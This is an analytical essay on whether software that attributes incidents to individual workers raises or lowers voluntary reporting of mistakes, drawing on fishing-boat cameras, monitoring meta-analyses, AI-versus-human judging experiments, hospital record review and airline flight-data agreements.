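Here c is the worker's loss from disclosing a mistake, including time, embarrassment and any punishment. The private benefit b might be relief, credit for honesty or seeing a fault repaired. The chance that somebody traces the mistake to the worker anyway is d, and h is the loss from being caught hiding it. The left side is the net loss from speaking up, and the right side is the expected loss from silence. In the experiments d was zero, and a worker who kept quiet risked only the manager's suspicion.

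Suppose an engineer at Hanna's company releases a change that garbles some customers' addresses. With c = 4, b = 1 and h = 10, reporting the fault leaves the engineer 3 worse off. Without an attribution tool, the chance d that somebody traces the fault to the engineer is 0.1. Staying silent then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the engineer hides the fault. A tool that matches customer complaints to recent changes raises d to 0.5 and the expected loss to 5, so the engineer reports it. Reporting becomes the better choice once d exceeds 0.3.

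The engineer who typed the wrong time limit three weeks before Hanna has a lower d, perhaps 0.02, because her slip caused no failure. With b = 1 and h = 10 as before, her expected loss from silence is 0.2. If she loses 1.1 by disclosing, her net loss is 0.1 and she reports the near miss. If she loses 2, her net loss is 1 and she says nothing. She switches at c = 1.2, so a small change in what she loses by reporting can decide whether the retailer learns about the missing unit.

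A tool that can't detect her slip could still raise that cost. Suppose she has read the message that named Hanna and expects the company to add anything she admits to the same kind of record. Her report would be the only evidence connecting her with the slip. If she thinks reporting carries a 9 per cent chance of a finding of fault that would cost her 10, c rises by 0.9, from 1.1 to 2. The same increase would not stop the engineer who garbled the addresses from reporting, because for that engineer c would become 4.9 and the net cost 3.9, which is still less than 5.

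The rule therefore predicts that when an organisation treats a tool's attributions as findings of fault, people will report more of what the tool can detect and less of what it can't. Total reporting could rise or fall. Suppose the burden of reporting varies evenly across staff, from 0 to 8 for incidents the tool can trace and from 0 to 3 for near misses it can't detect, and the tool adds 0.9 to everyone's burden.

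| | Incidents the tool can trace | Near misses it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being traced, before and after | 0.1, then 0.5 | 0.02 throughout |
| Share disclosed before the tool | 25% | 40% |
| Share disclosed after the tool | 64% | 10% |
| Reports before, from 100 incidents and 200 near misses | 25 | 80 |
| Reports after | 64 | 20 |

In this example, the total falls from 105 reports to 84, although reports of traceable incidents more than double. With only 50 near misses, the total would have risen from 45 to 69, and a manager looking only at the total might have concluded that the tool had improved reporting.

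The rule also helps to explain an earlier experiment by economists. In *To hide or not to hide?*, Baader, Bowen and colleagues (2024) varied whether employees could report a mistake anonymously and how likely the organisation was to respond. Anonymity lowers c, and a more likely response raises b. Together they increased reporting by about 20 percentage points, and each strengthened the other's effect. Someone with c = 4, b = 1 and almost no chance of being traced would stay silent if only c fell to 2.5 or only b rose to 2.5, but would report if both changed.

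### Cameras on fishing boats

The best field evidence for the first half of the prediction comes from commercial fishing. Fishers must record in a logbook what they catch, what they throw back and any protected animals they catch by accident, and regulators have long suspected that the last two entries are incomplete. In July 2015 Australia's fisheries regulator put cameras on boats in several fisheries and began checking about 10 per cent of each boat's hauls against its logbook. *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) compared logbooks from the two years after the cameras were introduced with those from the six years before.

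In the eastern tuna fishery, the 28 boats that had fished in every year reported throwing back significantly more fish. Reported accidental catches of turtles rose from 2 to 12 per million hooks, and those of seabirds from 0.6 to 5.4. But the boats reported no significant increase in the fish they kept. This fits the rule well, because officials already checked those fish on landing, so cameras could hardly raise the chance of discovery.

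Two other results suggest that a camera has little effect unless somebody uses the footage. Emery and colleagues cite a trial in Palau, run without random audits or feedback to the boats, in which reported catches didn't differ between boats with and without cameras. In an Australian gillnet fishery, managers said they would tolerate incomplete records of discarded fish for the time being, and reported discards rose only for the main target species. The managers had made dolphins and seals a priority, and reports of dolphins rose about elevenfold and reports of seals about twelvefold.

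Similar increases followed in New Zealand. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham (2020), in *Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial*, found that snapper boats in a voluntary trial reported catching 8.9 seabirds per million hooks, up from 4.4 before the trial. After adjusting for season, vessel and the presence of human observers, they estimated the increase at 1.6 to 2.2 times. After New Zealand made cameras compulsory on many boats, RNZ (2024) reported that recorded dolphin captures had risen sevenfold and albatross captures had more than tripled. The Otago Daily Times later reported a sixfold rise for dolphins in *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*.

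These are before-and-after comparisons, so changes in the number of animals or in where boats fished may explain part of the rise. Emery and colleagues thought such changes were unlikely to explain all of it, partly because turtles, seabirds and marine mammals breed too slowly for their numbers to jump in two years. The comparison with workplaces is also loose. A fisher's licence requires them to record a dolphin in the logbook, whereas an engineer who admits a near miss is volunteering information about her own competence.

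The second half of the prediction, that reports of unseen events will fall, has not been tested directly, and the fishing studies offer almost no evidence on it. Fisheries New Zealand's *Protected species capture interactions* (2023) found that fishers on boats with neither a camera nor an observer reported fewer captures than statistical estimates implied, though the estimates were probably too high. This suggests that people under-report what nobody can check, but not that cameras elsewhere made them report less.

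### What the prediction depends on

The second half depends most on whether staff have more to lose by disclosing. If the retailer kept voluntary reports away from the attribution tool's records and from anyone who could discipline the people who wrote them, c might stay at 1.1 and the near miss would still be reported. If staff trusted the company more after seeing how it handled the tool's findings, c could fall.

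The first half depends on treating people who own up better than people who get caught. In the rule, h is much larger than c. If the organisation punished both alike, so that h and c were both 4, the engineer who garbled the addresses would own up only if the chance of being traced were at least 75 per cent. Amazon's scoring formula counts a camera event whether or not the driver mentions it, so it gives drivers no such reason to come forward. Denmark's aviation law, by contrast, gave immunity to people who reported and made it an offence not to report.

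A tool's coverage can also exaggerate the chance of being traced. Seafood New Zealand's *The value add of cameras* reports that the regulator reviewed about 27 per cent of boat footage in 2024–25, concentrating on trips that involved protected species. Errors lower the chance too. If the retailer's tool named the wrong engineer in half of the cases it traced, d would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the expected cost of silence to 2.5. The engineer who garbled the addresses would go back to hiding the mistake, and a colleague might take the blame.

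People act on what they believe the chance of being identified to be, and they may be far off. If the engineer with the near miss wrongly thought that the settings page recorded every keystroke, she might put d at 0.3, and she would then report her slip even at a cost of 2. People also need time to decide. The retailer's tool posted Hanna's name six minutes into the outage, which left her little time to come forward first, though she could still explain why she had typed 30.

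Sloof and colleagues' model was more detailed than this rule, and people's answers about the drinks factory supported it, but its prediction failed when participants played for real money. That is a reason for caution about the whole approach. The rule is useful for predicting the direction of a change, but its numbers should not be taken as estimates.

An organisation could test the prediction by sorting its types of incident into those the tool can trace and those it can't before switching the tool on, and then comparing reports of each type with reports at similar sites without the tool. The first half of the prediction would be wrong if reports of traceable incidents didn't rise even though staff expected the tool to catch them and knew that owning up would earn them better treatment. The second half would be wrong if reports of untraceable incidents held steady while people came to fear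 the tool's findings. The test would need a separate measure of how many incidents happened, since a tool that made people more careful would also reduce reports.

Sloof and colleagues' experiment could provide that measure, because the computer records every mistake. Researchers could have the computer reveal hidden arithmetic mistakes to the manager half of the time, but never hidden colour mistakes. The manager would also see a running total of each worker's traced and admitted mistakes, so workers would have more to lose by admitting either kind. The rule predicts that they would admit more arithmetic mistakes and fewer colour mistakes than workers in the original version.

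## How do workers respond to being monitored and judged by software?

In an experiment like that, workers would have a few euros at stake. At work, monitoring software can also make people anxious, resentful or less willing to do more than the job requires, and any of these could affect whether they report a mistake. Researchers have measured such reactions since the 1980s and more recently have compared software with human judges. They have hardly ever measured reporting itself, so their findings are only indirect evidence about it.

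### Small average effects

Electronic performance monitoring is the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how employees work. Two teams have published meta-analyses of it, which pool the results of many studies into one estimate. One team, Ravid, White and colleagues, pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020) and found a small gain in task performance. Their final version, published in 2023, covered 94 samples and 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but did find that monitoring raises stress.

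Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, reached a similar result from 70 samples. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress and −0.01 with performance, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. The two teams searched much the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

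Suppose a company monitors half of a large workforce, and stress follows bell curves of equal width in both halves. With the figure of 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored employee would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. With the higher estimate of 0.19 in the early version by Ravid and colleagues, the share would be about 61%.

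An average this small can hide workplaces where monitoring does real harm and others where it helps. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true effect on stress varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, monitoring would reduce stress in a little over a quarter of settings. Ravid and colleagues found less variation and concluded that monitoring raises stress whatever its purpose. That conclusion is weak for safety monitoring, where it rests on four samples and the range of plausible values runs from −0.04 to 0.37.

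Laboratory studies found that monitoring had no effect on stress, whereas studies in real workplaces found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress. In one laboratory experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, so they had little to lose. In the workplace studies, researchers could rarely choose at random whom to monitor, and employers may monitor most closely in jobs that were already stressful, such as call-centre work. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, long before cameras scored delivery drivers.

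The outcome closest to hiding a mistake is counterproductive work behaviour, such as doing less than agreed, wasting the employer's resources or humiliating colleagues. Employers monitor people partly to catch this behaviour, but Siegel and colleagues found slightly more of it under monitoring (a correlation of 0.09, from 11 samples). They suggest that employees may take monitoring as a sign of distrust and want to get even.

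Stress probably explains only part of the link between monitoring and such behaviour. The correlation is about 0.11 between monitoring and stress, and about 0.27 between stress and such behaviour in general. If monitoring worked only by raising stress, its own correlation with the behaviour should be about 0.11 × 0.27, or 0.03. The true figure could be as low as 0.02, however, so it is only a guess that resentment also plays a part. If it does, an employee who feels distrusted could retaliate by keeping quiet about a fault without anyone knowing.

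### Purpose, transparency and feedback

How an organisation monitors people matters more for their attitudes than whether it monitors them. The 2020 meta-analysis compared how several monitoring arrangements correlated with attitudes such as job satisfaction, commitment and a sense of being treated fairly.

| Kind of monitoring | Compared with | Samples | Correlation with favourable attitudes | Plausible range |
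|---|---|---|---|---|
| For appraisal, loss prevention or profit | No monitoring | 9 | −0.20 | −0.38 to −0.03 |
| For safety or administration | No monitoring | 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Without a stated purpose | No monitoring | 3 | −0.27 | −0.59 to 0.05 |
| More transparent | Less transparent | 13 | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.39 |
| More under employees' control | Less under their control | 10 | 0.24 | 0.12 to 0.36 |
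| More invasive | Less invasive | 17 | −0.17 | −0.25 to −0.08 |

Monitoring is transparent when employees know what it records, when, and why. It is more invasive when it covers more of what they do, tracks individuals instead of groups, or gives them less say over how and when it happens. More invasive monitoring was associated with worse performance, although this finding is based on only six samples.

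Transparency in this sense is different from publicity. Showing Hanna's name to the whole company did not explain how the tool worked. Her employer would have been transparent if it had told its engineers, before switching the tool on, that the software matches failures to the change log and posts the author's name.

The figures for each monitoring purpose suggest that people mind cameras used for safety less than cameras used to judge their performance. The Florida city in effect moved its cameras from the table's safety row to its appraisal row when it began to allow discipline over footage. But the safety row has only three samples, and Siegel and colleagues found no reliable difference between purposes in their own data. Neither team could tell whether monitoring meant to help people improve is less stressful, because too few studies had measured it.

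Feedback and targets made a clearer difference. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.31 where the system gave employees feedback and −0.10 where it didn't. The correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without. Monitoring with performance targets was also linked to lower satisfaction (−0.25, against −0.08 without targets), though not to more stress. A delivery driver who hears an alert in the cab and gets a weekly rating works with both feedback and targets. The studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

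These results don't show whether people mind monitoring less when software records a team's results instead of each person's, which matters for attribution tools. Ravid and colleagues found only two studies that compared more and less specific monitoring, too few for a separate estimate. They also found only two on whether transparency reduces stress.

### The case for monitoring

The finding that monitoring does not improve performance applies to jobs as a whole. Siegel and colleagues left out studies of electronic hand-hygiene monitoring in hospitals because handwashing is a single, well-defined act. Harsh braking is a similarly narrow behavior, and there is better evidence that monitoring can change it.

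In a 2011 study funded by the US regulator of trucking safety, Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech worked with two haulage companies whose trucks carried video event recorders. For the first four weeks, the devices recorded risky events without alerting drivers or letting managers see the clips. For the next 13 weeks, a light came on to show drivers that the device had recorded something, and managers used the clips to coach them. Risky events per 10,000 miles fell by 37 per cent at one company and 52 per cent at the other. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

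A 2017 study by researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health used a stronger design. The researchers collected data for about two years from devices fitted to 315 vehicles at two companies. One group of drivers got only a warning light after a harsh manoeuvre, a second got the light and also watched the videos with a supervisor who coached them, and a control group was recorded without any feedback. Risky driving fell significantly more among the coached drivers than in either of the other groups, and the light alone did no better than no feedback.

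So the benefit probably came from a supervisor sitting down with the driver, while the software chose the clips. Both studies used data from commercially available devices, but public money paid for the research, which makes the results more credible than figures from a supplier or employer, such as Amazon's claim about its crash rate. However, both studies counted risky events that the device had recorded and did not show how many crashes coaching prevented. Drivers can learn what sets a device off, as the drivers who stop once for the camera and again for the traffic have done. A driver who has only learned to brake just below the threshold would look safer without being much safer. Neither study examined whether coached drivers became more or less willing to mention a near miss that the device had not recorded.

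Studies of office work offer weaker support. *The Invisible Eye?* found in two call-centre field studies that employees did better on measures of call quality when they were assessed more often. The assessments also measured call quality, so the finding is weak evidence about work that the monitoring didn't cover.

### Software or a person as the judge

These studies all compare monitoring with no monitoring, or one kind of monitoring with another. An organisation could use a person instead of an attribution tool, so it also matters whether people respond differently to the two. Nikolova (2026) tested this for workplace safety in *Let Me Check on You*, an experiment with 2,172 Dutch adults.

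Participants read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker in a large plant that followed the safety rules and had a friendly atmosphere, and they rated the job. They then read that the plant was introducing a system to watch for faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of tiredness, and to give immediate advice, such as taking a break. They were randomly assigned to read that trained supervisors, an AI system or both would do the monitoring. The descriptions were otherwise the same, including the aim of preventing accidents.

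Participants thought the worker would be less satisfied under AI alone than under human supervisors, by 0.15 standard deviations, or about a sixth of a point on a seven-point scale. They also thought the worker would find the job less meaningful (by 0.11) and less useful to society (by 0.10), although the job was the same. They rated the AI systems as equally effective at improving health and safety, but less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity.

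Combining AI with human supervisors made almost no difference. The falls were 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, although Nikolova had expected human involvement to make them smaller. This result gives employers no reason to expect that involving a supervisor will make a tool welcome. But the supervisors in the scenario shared the monitoring, and the scenario did not specify whether anyone could overturn a mistaken alert, which employees may care about more.

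The effects are small, and the participants were guessing how an imagined worker would feel. Their average age was about 55, and only about half had jobs. But Nikolova registered the design in advance, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity that does not sell camera systems, funded the study.

Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek of Cornell University found stronger reactions when people received criticism. Dean (2024), in *Study*, describes their four experiments, which had nearly 1,200 participants. In two of them, people came up with ideas for a theme park online while either a research assistant or what they believed was an AI monitored them. After several minutes they were told that they weren't producing enough ideas and should try harder. The message was the same either way, but in one of the experiments more than 30 per cent of the people monitored by AI criticised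 the monitoring, compared with about 7 per cent of those monitored by the assistant. The AI groups also went on to produce fewer ideas.

In another of the experiments, participants imagined working in a call centre where either people or AI analysed some of their calls. When the analysis was used to evaluate them, participants felt less autonomy and a greater wish to quit when AI did it than when people did. Neither difference appeared when the analysis was used to help them improve. Zitek's explanation is that people object to an evaluation that comes "straight from the data", with no chance to put it in context. The message that named Hanna also gave her no chance to add context.

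### Who puts in less effort

The theme-park experiments measured a few minutes of work. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) studied voluntary effort, which is closer to reporting. They asked 1,491 American volunteers to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. Some were told that people would rate the message, and others that an AI would. Some could also earn money for a good rating.

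The researchers timed the participants' writing without telling them. Among those who cared less about food shortages than the median participant, the prospect of an AI rating cut writing time by 36 to 40 seconds, or 12 to 14 per cent. It had no detectable effect among those who cared more. Paying for good messages made people write for longer, but among those who cared less it did not remove the gap in writing time between AI and human rating.

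The main reason for the fall in effort seems to have been that participants doubted the AI could recognise a good message. They also thought it less fair and less transparent, but these opinions explained much less of the fall. Abel and colleagues tried to reassure one group by truthfully explaining that the AI was instructed to look for messages that were sympathetic, moving and relatable. The participants believed this, but it improved neither their opinion of the process nor their effort.

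A week later, the volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median and were invited to write a campaign slogan for no pay. Among those told they had scored below the median, the ones rated by AI put less effort into the slogan than the ones rated by people, though the difference was statistically significant only for volunteers who had not been offered money the first time. There was no significant difference among those told they had scored above the median.

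Writing up a near miss is also extra work that an employee can do carefully, carelessly or not at all. If employees behave like the volunteers, an organisation that lets software judge them would still get reports from its most dedicated staff but lose some from everyone else. Employees whom the software had already judged badly would be among the first to stop reporting. However, this prediction comes from a writing task in which the volunteers weren't risking their jobs or admitting mistakes.

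People do not always react worse to control by software than to control by a person. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reports an online experiment in which one participant worked for another by moving sliders to the middle of a line within a time limit. In some rounds the worker earned nothing unless she placed a minimum number correctly. Either the participant she worked for or a simple algorithm decided whether this minimum applied. Workers produced more when the person imposed it, but not when the algorithm did. But afterwards, workers whom a person had controlled were less likely to entrust that person with any of their money. More exploratory results also suggested that workers resented control by a person more than control by the algorithm.

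The two kinds of result fit together if people separate rules from judgements. The slider minimum was a rule that anyone could check, and imposing it showed an expectation that the worker would slack only when a person, not an algorithm, chose to do so. Rating a message or telling somebody to try harder requires a judgement about quality, which people doubt that software can make. Attribution tools both apply rules, as in an alert that a van came within 0.6 seconds of the vehicle in front, and imply judgements, as in a "diversion risk" score for a nurse. No experiment has tested this distinction with attribution tools, but it would explain why a driver might accept an accurate speed reading and still resent a label such as "distracted".

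### Speaking up to software

Some researchers have found that people would rather raise a concern with software than with a human boss. Wang, Sun and colleagues, in *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, asked 186 people in China to imagine working in three jobs: driving for a platform, making electronic components and selling. In each job, a superior controlled their tasks, appraisals and pay. Half of the participants had a human team leader, and the other half had an AI system that had run for three years and could reason and hold a conversation. In the scenario, participants had noticed a flaw in a procedure the superior had designed, and the superior asked whether employees were dissatisfied with anything. Participants then rated how willing they would be to mention the flaw, from 1 to 9.

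Willingness to speak averaged 7.13 with the AI system and 6.70 with the team leader. In a second experiment, with 198 people, the preference for AI held when the problem was an unfair division of work but disappeared when it was a conflict between colleagues. A third experiment suggested a reason. Participants saw the AI superior as fairer, and this was associated with greater psychological safety, which was associated with more willingness to speak.

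These results don't necessarily contradict the American volunteers' view that AI was less fair or the Dutch participants' view that it was less respectful, because the Chinese experiments tested a different act. Their participants were offering a suggestion about somebody else's procedure, so they risked offending a superior, a risk that software removes. Staff at the American cancer department liked their reporting website for a similar reason. An employee who admits a mistake risks a finding against herself, which software can store for years and show to anybody with access. Replacing a manager with software could therefore make disclosure less embarrassing but raise the expected punishment, and the net effect on disclosure would depend on what happens to the record.

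The engineer who caught her own wrong value could suggest to such software that the settings page show a unit, without admitting her mistake or explaining how she found the problem. The retailer would learn what to fix but not how close it had come to an outage, so it might put the suggestion at the bottom of its list.

Unlike many real systems, the imagined AI superior also asked employees what was wrong and could discuss the answer. All of these experiments by Wang and colleagues used written scenarios, so they recorded only what people thought they would do. Differences between countries could also matter, but no study has run the same scenarios in China, the Netherlands and the United States.

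### Silence among delivery workers

In app-based work, algorithms assign jobs, set pay and measure performance, an arrangement known as algorithmic management. *Tensions in algorithmic HRM* (Duggan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of food-delivery workers, describes an "enforced silence" in which workers struggle to raise concerns or contest decisions. The workers became frustrated, cynical and detached, and some found private ways of coping. People and groups outside the platform could make the silence worse or relieve it.

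In August 2026, Erbil and Özbilgin, in *Silenced by design*, published an analysis of interviews with 41 gig workers in Turkey, where the stakes for safety are plain. Courier organisations there counted at least 63 deaths in 2024, mainly from accidents under time pressure. The interviews point to three processes:

- The platforms give workers no real way to negotiate or appeal.
- Workers come to treat the platform's numbers as objective, change their behaviour in advance to avoid penalties, and blame themselves when their scores fall.
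- They talk to one another instead, in encrypted groups where they share information and support.

Self-blame could hinder learning as much as the lack of an appeal does. A courier who thinks a delivery was late because he was too slow has no reason to tell anyone that the promised time was impossible. People in the experiments on AI teammates also took more responsibility when their partner was an AI. If a person agrees with a finding of fault, the organisation loses the witness best placed to describe the other contributing factors.

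Couriers still talk about their work in the encrypted groups. Information about a dangerous junction or an unworkable schedule could spread quickly among them without reaching anyone able to change the route or schedule. A platform that counted only the complaints in its own system might conclude that nothing was wrong.

It is harder to say how much of the silence comes from the software, because Erbil and Özbilgin did not interview couriers who worked for human dispatchers under the same laws. In Turkey fewer than 14 per cent of workers belong to a union, the government routinely suspends strikes, and couriers are formally self-employed. Erbil and Özbilgin therefore attribute the silence to the combination of the platforms and the political system. Hospital nurses and software engineers typically have a manager, a reporting system and more legal protection, so the interviews describe what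 can happen when those are missing.

### The missing field study

No field study appears to have counted voluntary reports before and after software began naming the people behind incidents. The experiments measured effort, complaints and what people said they would do. The meta-analyses covered satisfaction, stress, performance and misconduct. Ravid and colleagues listed as open questions whether safety monitoring changes safety behaviour and how monitoring affects an organisation's climate and culture. The fishing-boat studies come closest, but they counted legally required records, not voluntary reports.

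The missing study would also face the problem Edmondson found on hospital wards, that a count of reports can't distinguish more errors from more openness about them. In a memorandum for the US transportation department's inspector general, Guzzetti (2012) noted that reported operational errors by air traffic controllers, in which aircraft came too close together, rose from 1,234 in the 2009 financial year to 1,887 in 2010. The Federal Aviation Administration attributed this 53 per cent increase mostly to better reporting, for instance through a voluntary programme for controllers. The agency, which employed the controllers, may have been right, but the totals alone could not confirm its explanation.

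## Can automatic recording replace voluntary reports, or work beside them?

A complete automatic count of the controllers' errors would have shown whether they made more errors in 2010 or only reported more. Many other incidents also leave a record that software can search. If software found enough of these incidents, an organisation might not need voluntary reports, and people's fear of reporting would matter much less.

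### How much voluntary reports miss

Hospitals provide the best test, because researchers can compare the reports staff filed with the patients' records. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, made this comparison for 5,375 patients in 14 Dutch hospitals. Nurses searched each record for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors then judged whether medical care had injured the patient. They found 498 of these injuries, called adverse events. Staff had reported 10 of them, or 2 per cent. Including patients' complaints and legal claims, 18 had been reported.

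American hospitals have done better but still miss many harmful events. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a July 2025 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covered patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 harmful events. Their reporting and surveillance systems had missed 49 per cent of these events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16 per cent.

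An earlier HHS OIG investigation, published in 2012, found that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14 per cent of harmful events. That figure counted only incident reports, while the later one also counted record reviews and automatic alerts. The increase that TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* presents as an improvement may therefore not mean that staff have become more willing to report.

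The hospitals' explanations for the events they missed strengthen the case for replacing voluntary reports. They said staff had not considered 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm, often because they were known side effects of treatment. Hospitals also commonly said that staff could not tell the event apart from the patient's illness (20 per cent) or that reporting it was not standard practice (16 per cent). Fear of blame is not among the reasons TechTarget lists, though hospitals have little incentive to mention it to a federal inspector. If the explanations are accurate, even a hospital that always treated staff fairly would miss most of these events, because people don't report what they don't regard as an incident.

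Software can search records for signs of harm even when no one thought the event worth reporting. It looks for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory value or a blood transfusion, and passes the record to a person who decides whether harm occurred. A review cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* found that voluntary reports pick up about 4 per cent as many adverse events as trigger-based review. For medication, *Medication-related adverse events in health care* reports that computerised methods and direct surveillance detect events at up to eight times the rate of voluntary reporting.

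Better detection would not fix everything. The hospitals in the 2025 report captured 94 of 266 events, investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. If they had captured all 266 and acted on them at the same rate, they would have made improvements after about 31, assuming their investigators could handle nearly three times as many cases.

### What a recording leaves out

The Dutch figures also show what a hospital would lose by giving up reports. Staff had filed 353 reports about patients in the sample, and only 12 described an injury that the doctors found. With record review alone, the hospitals would have learned of 488 injuries that staff had not reported, but they would have lost the other 341 reports. Dutch hospitals ask staff to report errors and hazards as well as injuries, so many of those reports probably concerned near misses. Some may have been trivial, and a few may have described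 injuries that the doctors overlooked.

Staff also seem to have reported the more preventable injuries. On a six-point scale of preventability, the doctors rated the ten injuries that staff reported at 4.6 on average, against 3.0 for those nobody reported, though ten cases are too few to prove much. Hospital administrators also saw value in staff reports. For its 2012 report, HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals that had reported events. They acknowledged that their reporting systems undercounted harm, but kept using them mainly because they valued what staff said about the events.

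If Hanna's company had recorded every keystroke on the settings page, the software would have captured the near miss, in which an engineer typed 30 and changed it to 30,000 before release. If five engineers made the same correction, the pattern would point to the missing unit without anyone admitting anything. But a single correction would look like an ordinary typing mistake, and only the engineer could explain that she had taken the number to be seconds. Recording also covers only what somebody has already decided to record, while people can report a hazard that nobody thought to measure, such as a reviewer who approves changes at the end of a double shift.

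### How airlines monitor flights

Airlines have combined automatic recording with voluntary reports for decades. The US aviation regulator's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (FAA, 2004) describes how the recording works. Suppose an airline sets a limit of 1,000 feet a minute for descent on approach, and one of its airliners descends at 1,300. A recorder on board typically stores the descent rate once a second, along with up to 2,000 other measurements. After the flight, software compares the data with the airline's limits, marks the descent as an "event", grades its severity and hides anything that would identify the crew.

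An analyst then checks whether the event is valid. A sensor may have failed, or the pilots may have done something unusual for a good reason. For example, the FAA describes an aircraft that leaves the radio beam for one runway because it is switching to the parallel runway. The software also measures every flight, including those that stayed within all the limits, so the airline knows what normal flying looks like.

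The FAA says patterns across many flights have proved more useful for finding systemic causes than the details of a single flight. If all of an airline's aircraft descend steeply into one airport, the airline can look at the approach to that airport. If only one aircraft type does, it can look at that type or the training for it. The airline doesn't need to know who was flying in either case.

Sometimes the pattern in the recorded data isn't enough, and somebody has to ask the crew what happened. That is the job of the gatekeeper, the only person allowed to link the data to a name. The gatekeeper is typically a serving captain chosen by the pilots' union, who works under agreed rules and can look up the crew only for a limited time. Nobody can start a follow-up with a pilot without the gatekeeper's agreement. *Flight Safety and Monitoring Programs*, from ALPA, the main US pilots' union, points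 out that a steep descent often has an innocent explanation, because air traffic control may have asked for it. The gatekeeper phones the pilots and passes on their explanation without the airline having to learn their names.

The airline and the union set out these rules in a written agreement. In Europe the regulator, EASA, publishes a guide to preparing one. IFALPA's *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023), a model from the international pilots' federation, concedes that flight data may not explain why an event occurred. Under its terms:

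- A pilot may decline to discuss an event and cannot suffer for declining.
- The airline can ask a pilot to take extra training, but not as a punishment, and nothing goes on the pilot's file.
- Identifying a crew to the rest of the monitoring group requires a unanimous decision, and the union has a representative in the group.
- If the data show an event that called for a report and nobody filed one, the union can ask the pilot to file it late. The airline must then treat it as if it had arrived on time.

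The rule on late reports removes one reason to report early, because a pilot loses nothing by waiting for the phone call. The airline gives up some pressure to report promptly, but in return has a good chance of getting a full account from a pilot it has already caught. The template is what pilots want airlines to sign, so actual agreements may offer less.

### Whether pilots kept reporting

Employees of US airlines voluntarily report events and hazards through the Aviation Safety Action Program. In *De-risking FOQA*, Norman (2021) describes the program as the qualitative counterpart of flight data monitoring and says the two provide most of what an airline knows about its daily flying. Norman, a pilot and gatekeeper at a US airline, writes that misuse of flight data has been rare. NASA's older reporting system began about two decades before American airlines took up routine monitoring and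 still receives tens of thousands of reports a year.

Recording has therefore not stopped pilots from reporting. But no study appears to have compared an airline's reports before and after it began monitoring, so it is unclear whether pilots would have reported more without it. Pilots also have legal protection for reporting that few other workers have, and they know the recorder has probably recorded any serious departure from the limits. Both give them reasons to report that would not apply to a slip no sensor could detect.

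The arrangement has broken down when one side doubted the other's restraint. In 2008 the voluntary reporting programme for American Airlines' pilots lapsed because the airline and the union could not agree on how far a report should protect its author from discipline. Flight data have raised a different problem, because the agreements cover particular recordings but newer devices also capture the same conduct. Since January 2020 aircraft in most US airspace have had to broadcast their position and speed. Anyone can collect these signals, work out details such as bank angle, and match them with air traffic control recordings on public websites. Norman warns that the federal rule keeping flight data out of enforcement cases covers only data from the monitoring programme, known in the US as FOQA. He wants airlines and unions to agree that "all data is FOQA data".

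Pilots in New Zealand have had similar worries. Reynolds, writing for their union in *NZALPA working with regulators and employers to determine data usage*, said that operators, and the companies they share data with, now had free access to flight data that used to be confidential. Apps that let pilots review their own flying could become another way around confidentiality rules. IFALPA's *Template Agreement on Pilot Self-Assessment Systems* would bar airlines from using such an app to identify or contact pilots, and would give them only combined figures.

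### Recorders in the operating theatre

Surgeons have borrowed the idea of the black box. The OR (operating room) Black Box records an operation using panoramic cameras, ceiling microphones and data from the anaesthesia monitor. Its inventor, the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov, founded the company that makes it. According to MIT Technology Review's *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us*, almost 40 institutions in North America and western Europe were using the device in 2024. The device's AI can count how often somebody opens the door or starts a conversation unrelated to the patient.

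*Implementing structured team debriefing using a Black Box in the operating room* (van Dalen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed account of the Black Box's use with a surgical team. Researchers in Amsterdam recorded 35 keyhole operations on the digestive system and nearby organs. The hospital's directors and works council, which represents employees, approved the project, and staff gave written consent. The system removed identifying details and sent the data to Canada, where deep-learning software flagged near misses. Surgeons and human-factors specialists then reviewed the whole recording to correct the software's mistakes. They produced a clip of about ten minutes with blurred faces and altered voices, and marked good moments in green and risky ones in red.

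The team watched the clip together about 14 working days after the operation. A professor of psychiatry led the discussion as an independent moderator, which gave people a chance to explain what the camera had shown. Staff rated the performance report 8.2 out of 10 and recommended the debriefing to colleagues in 98 per cent of the completed questionnaires.

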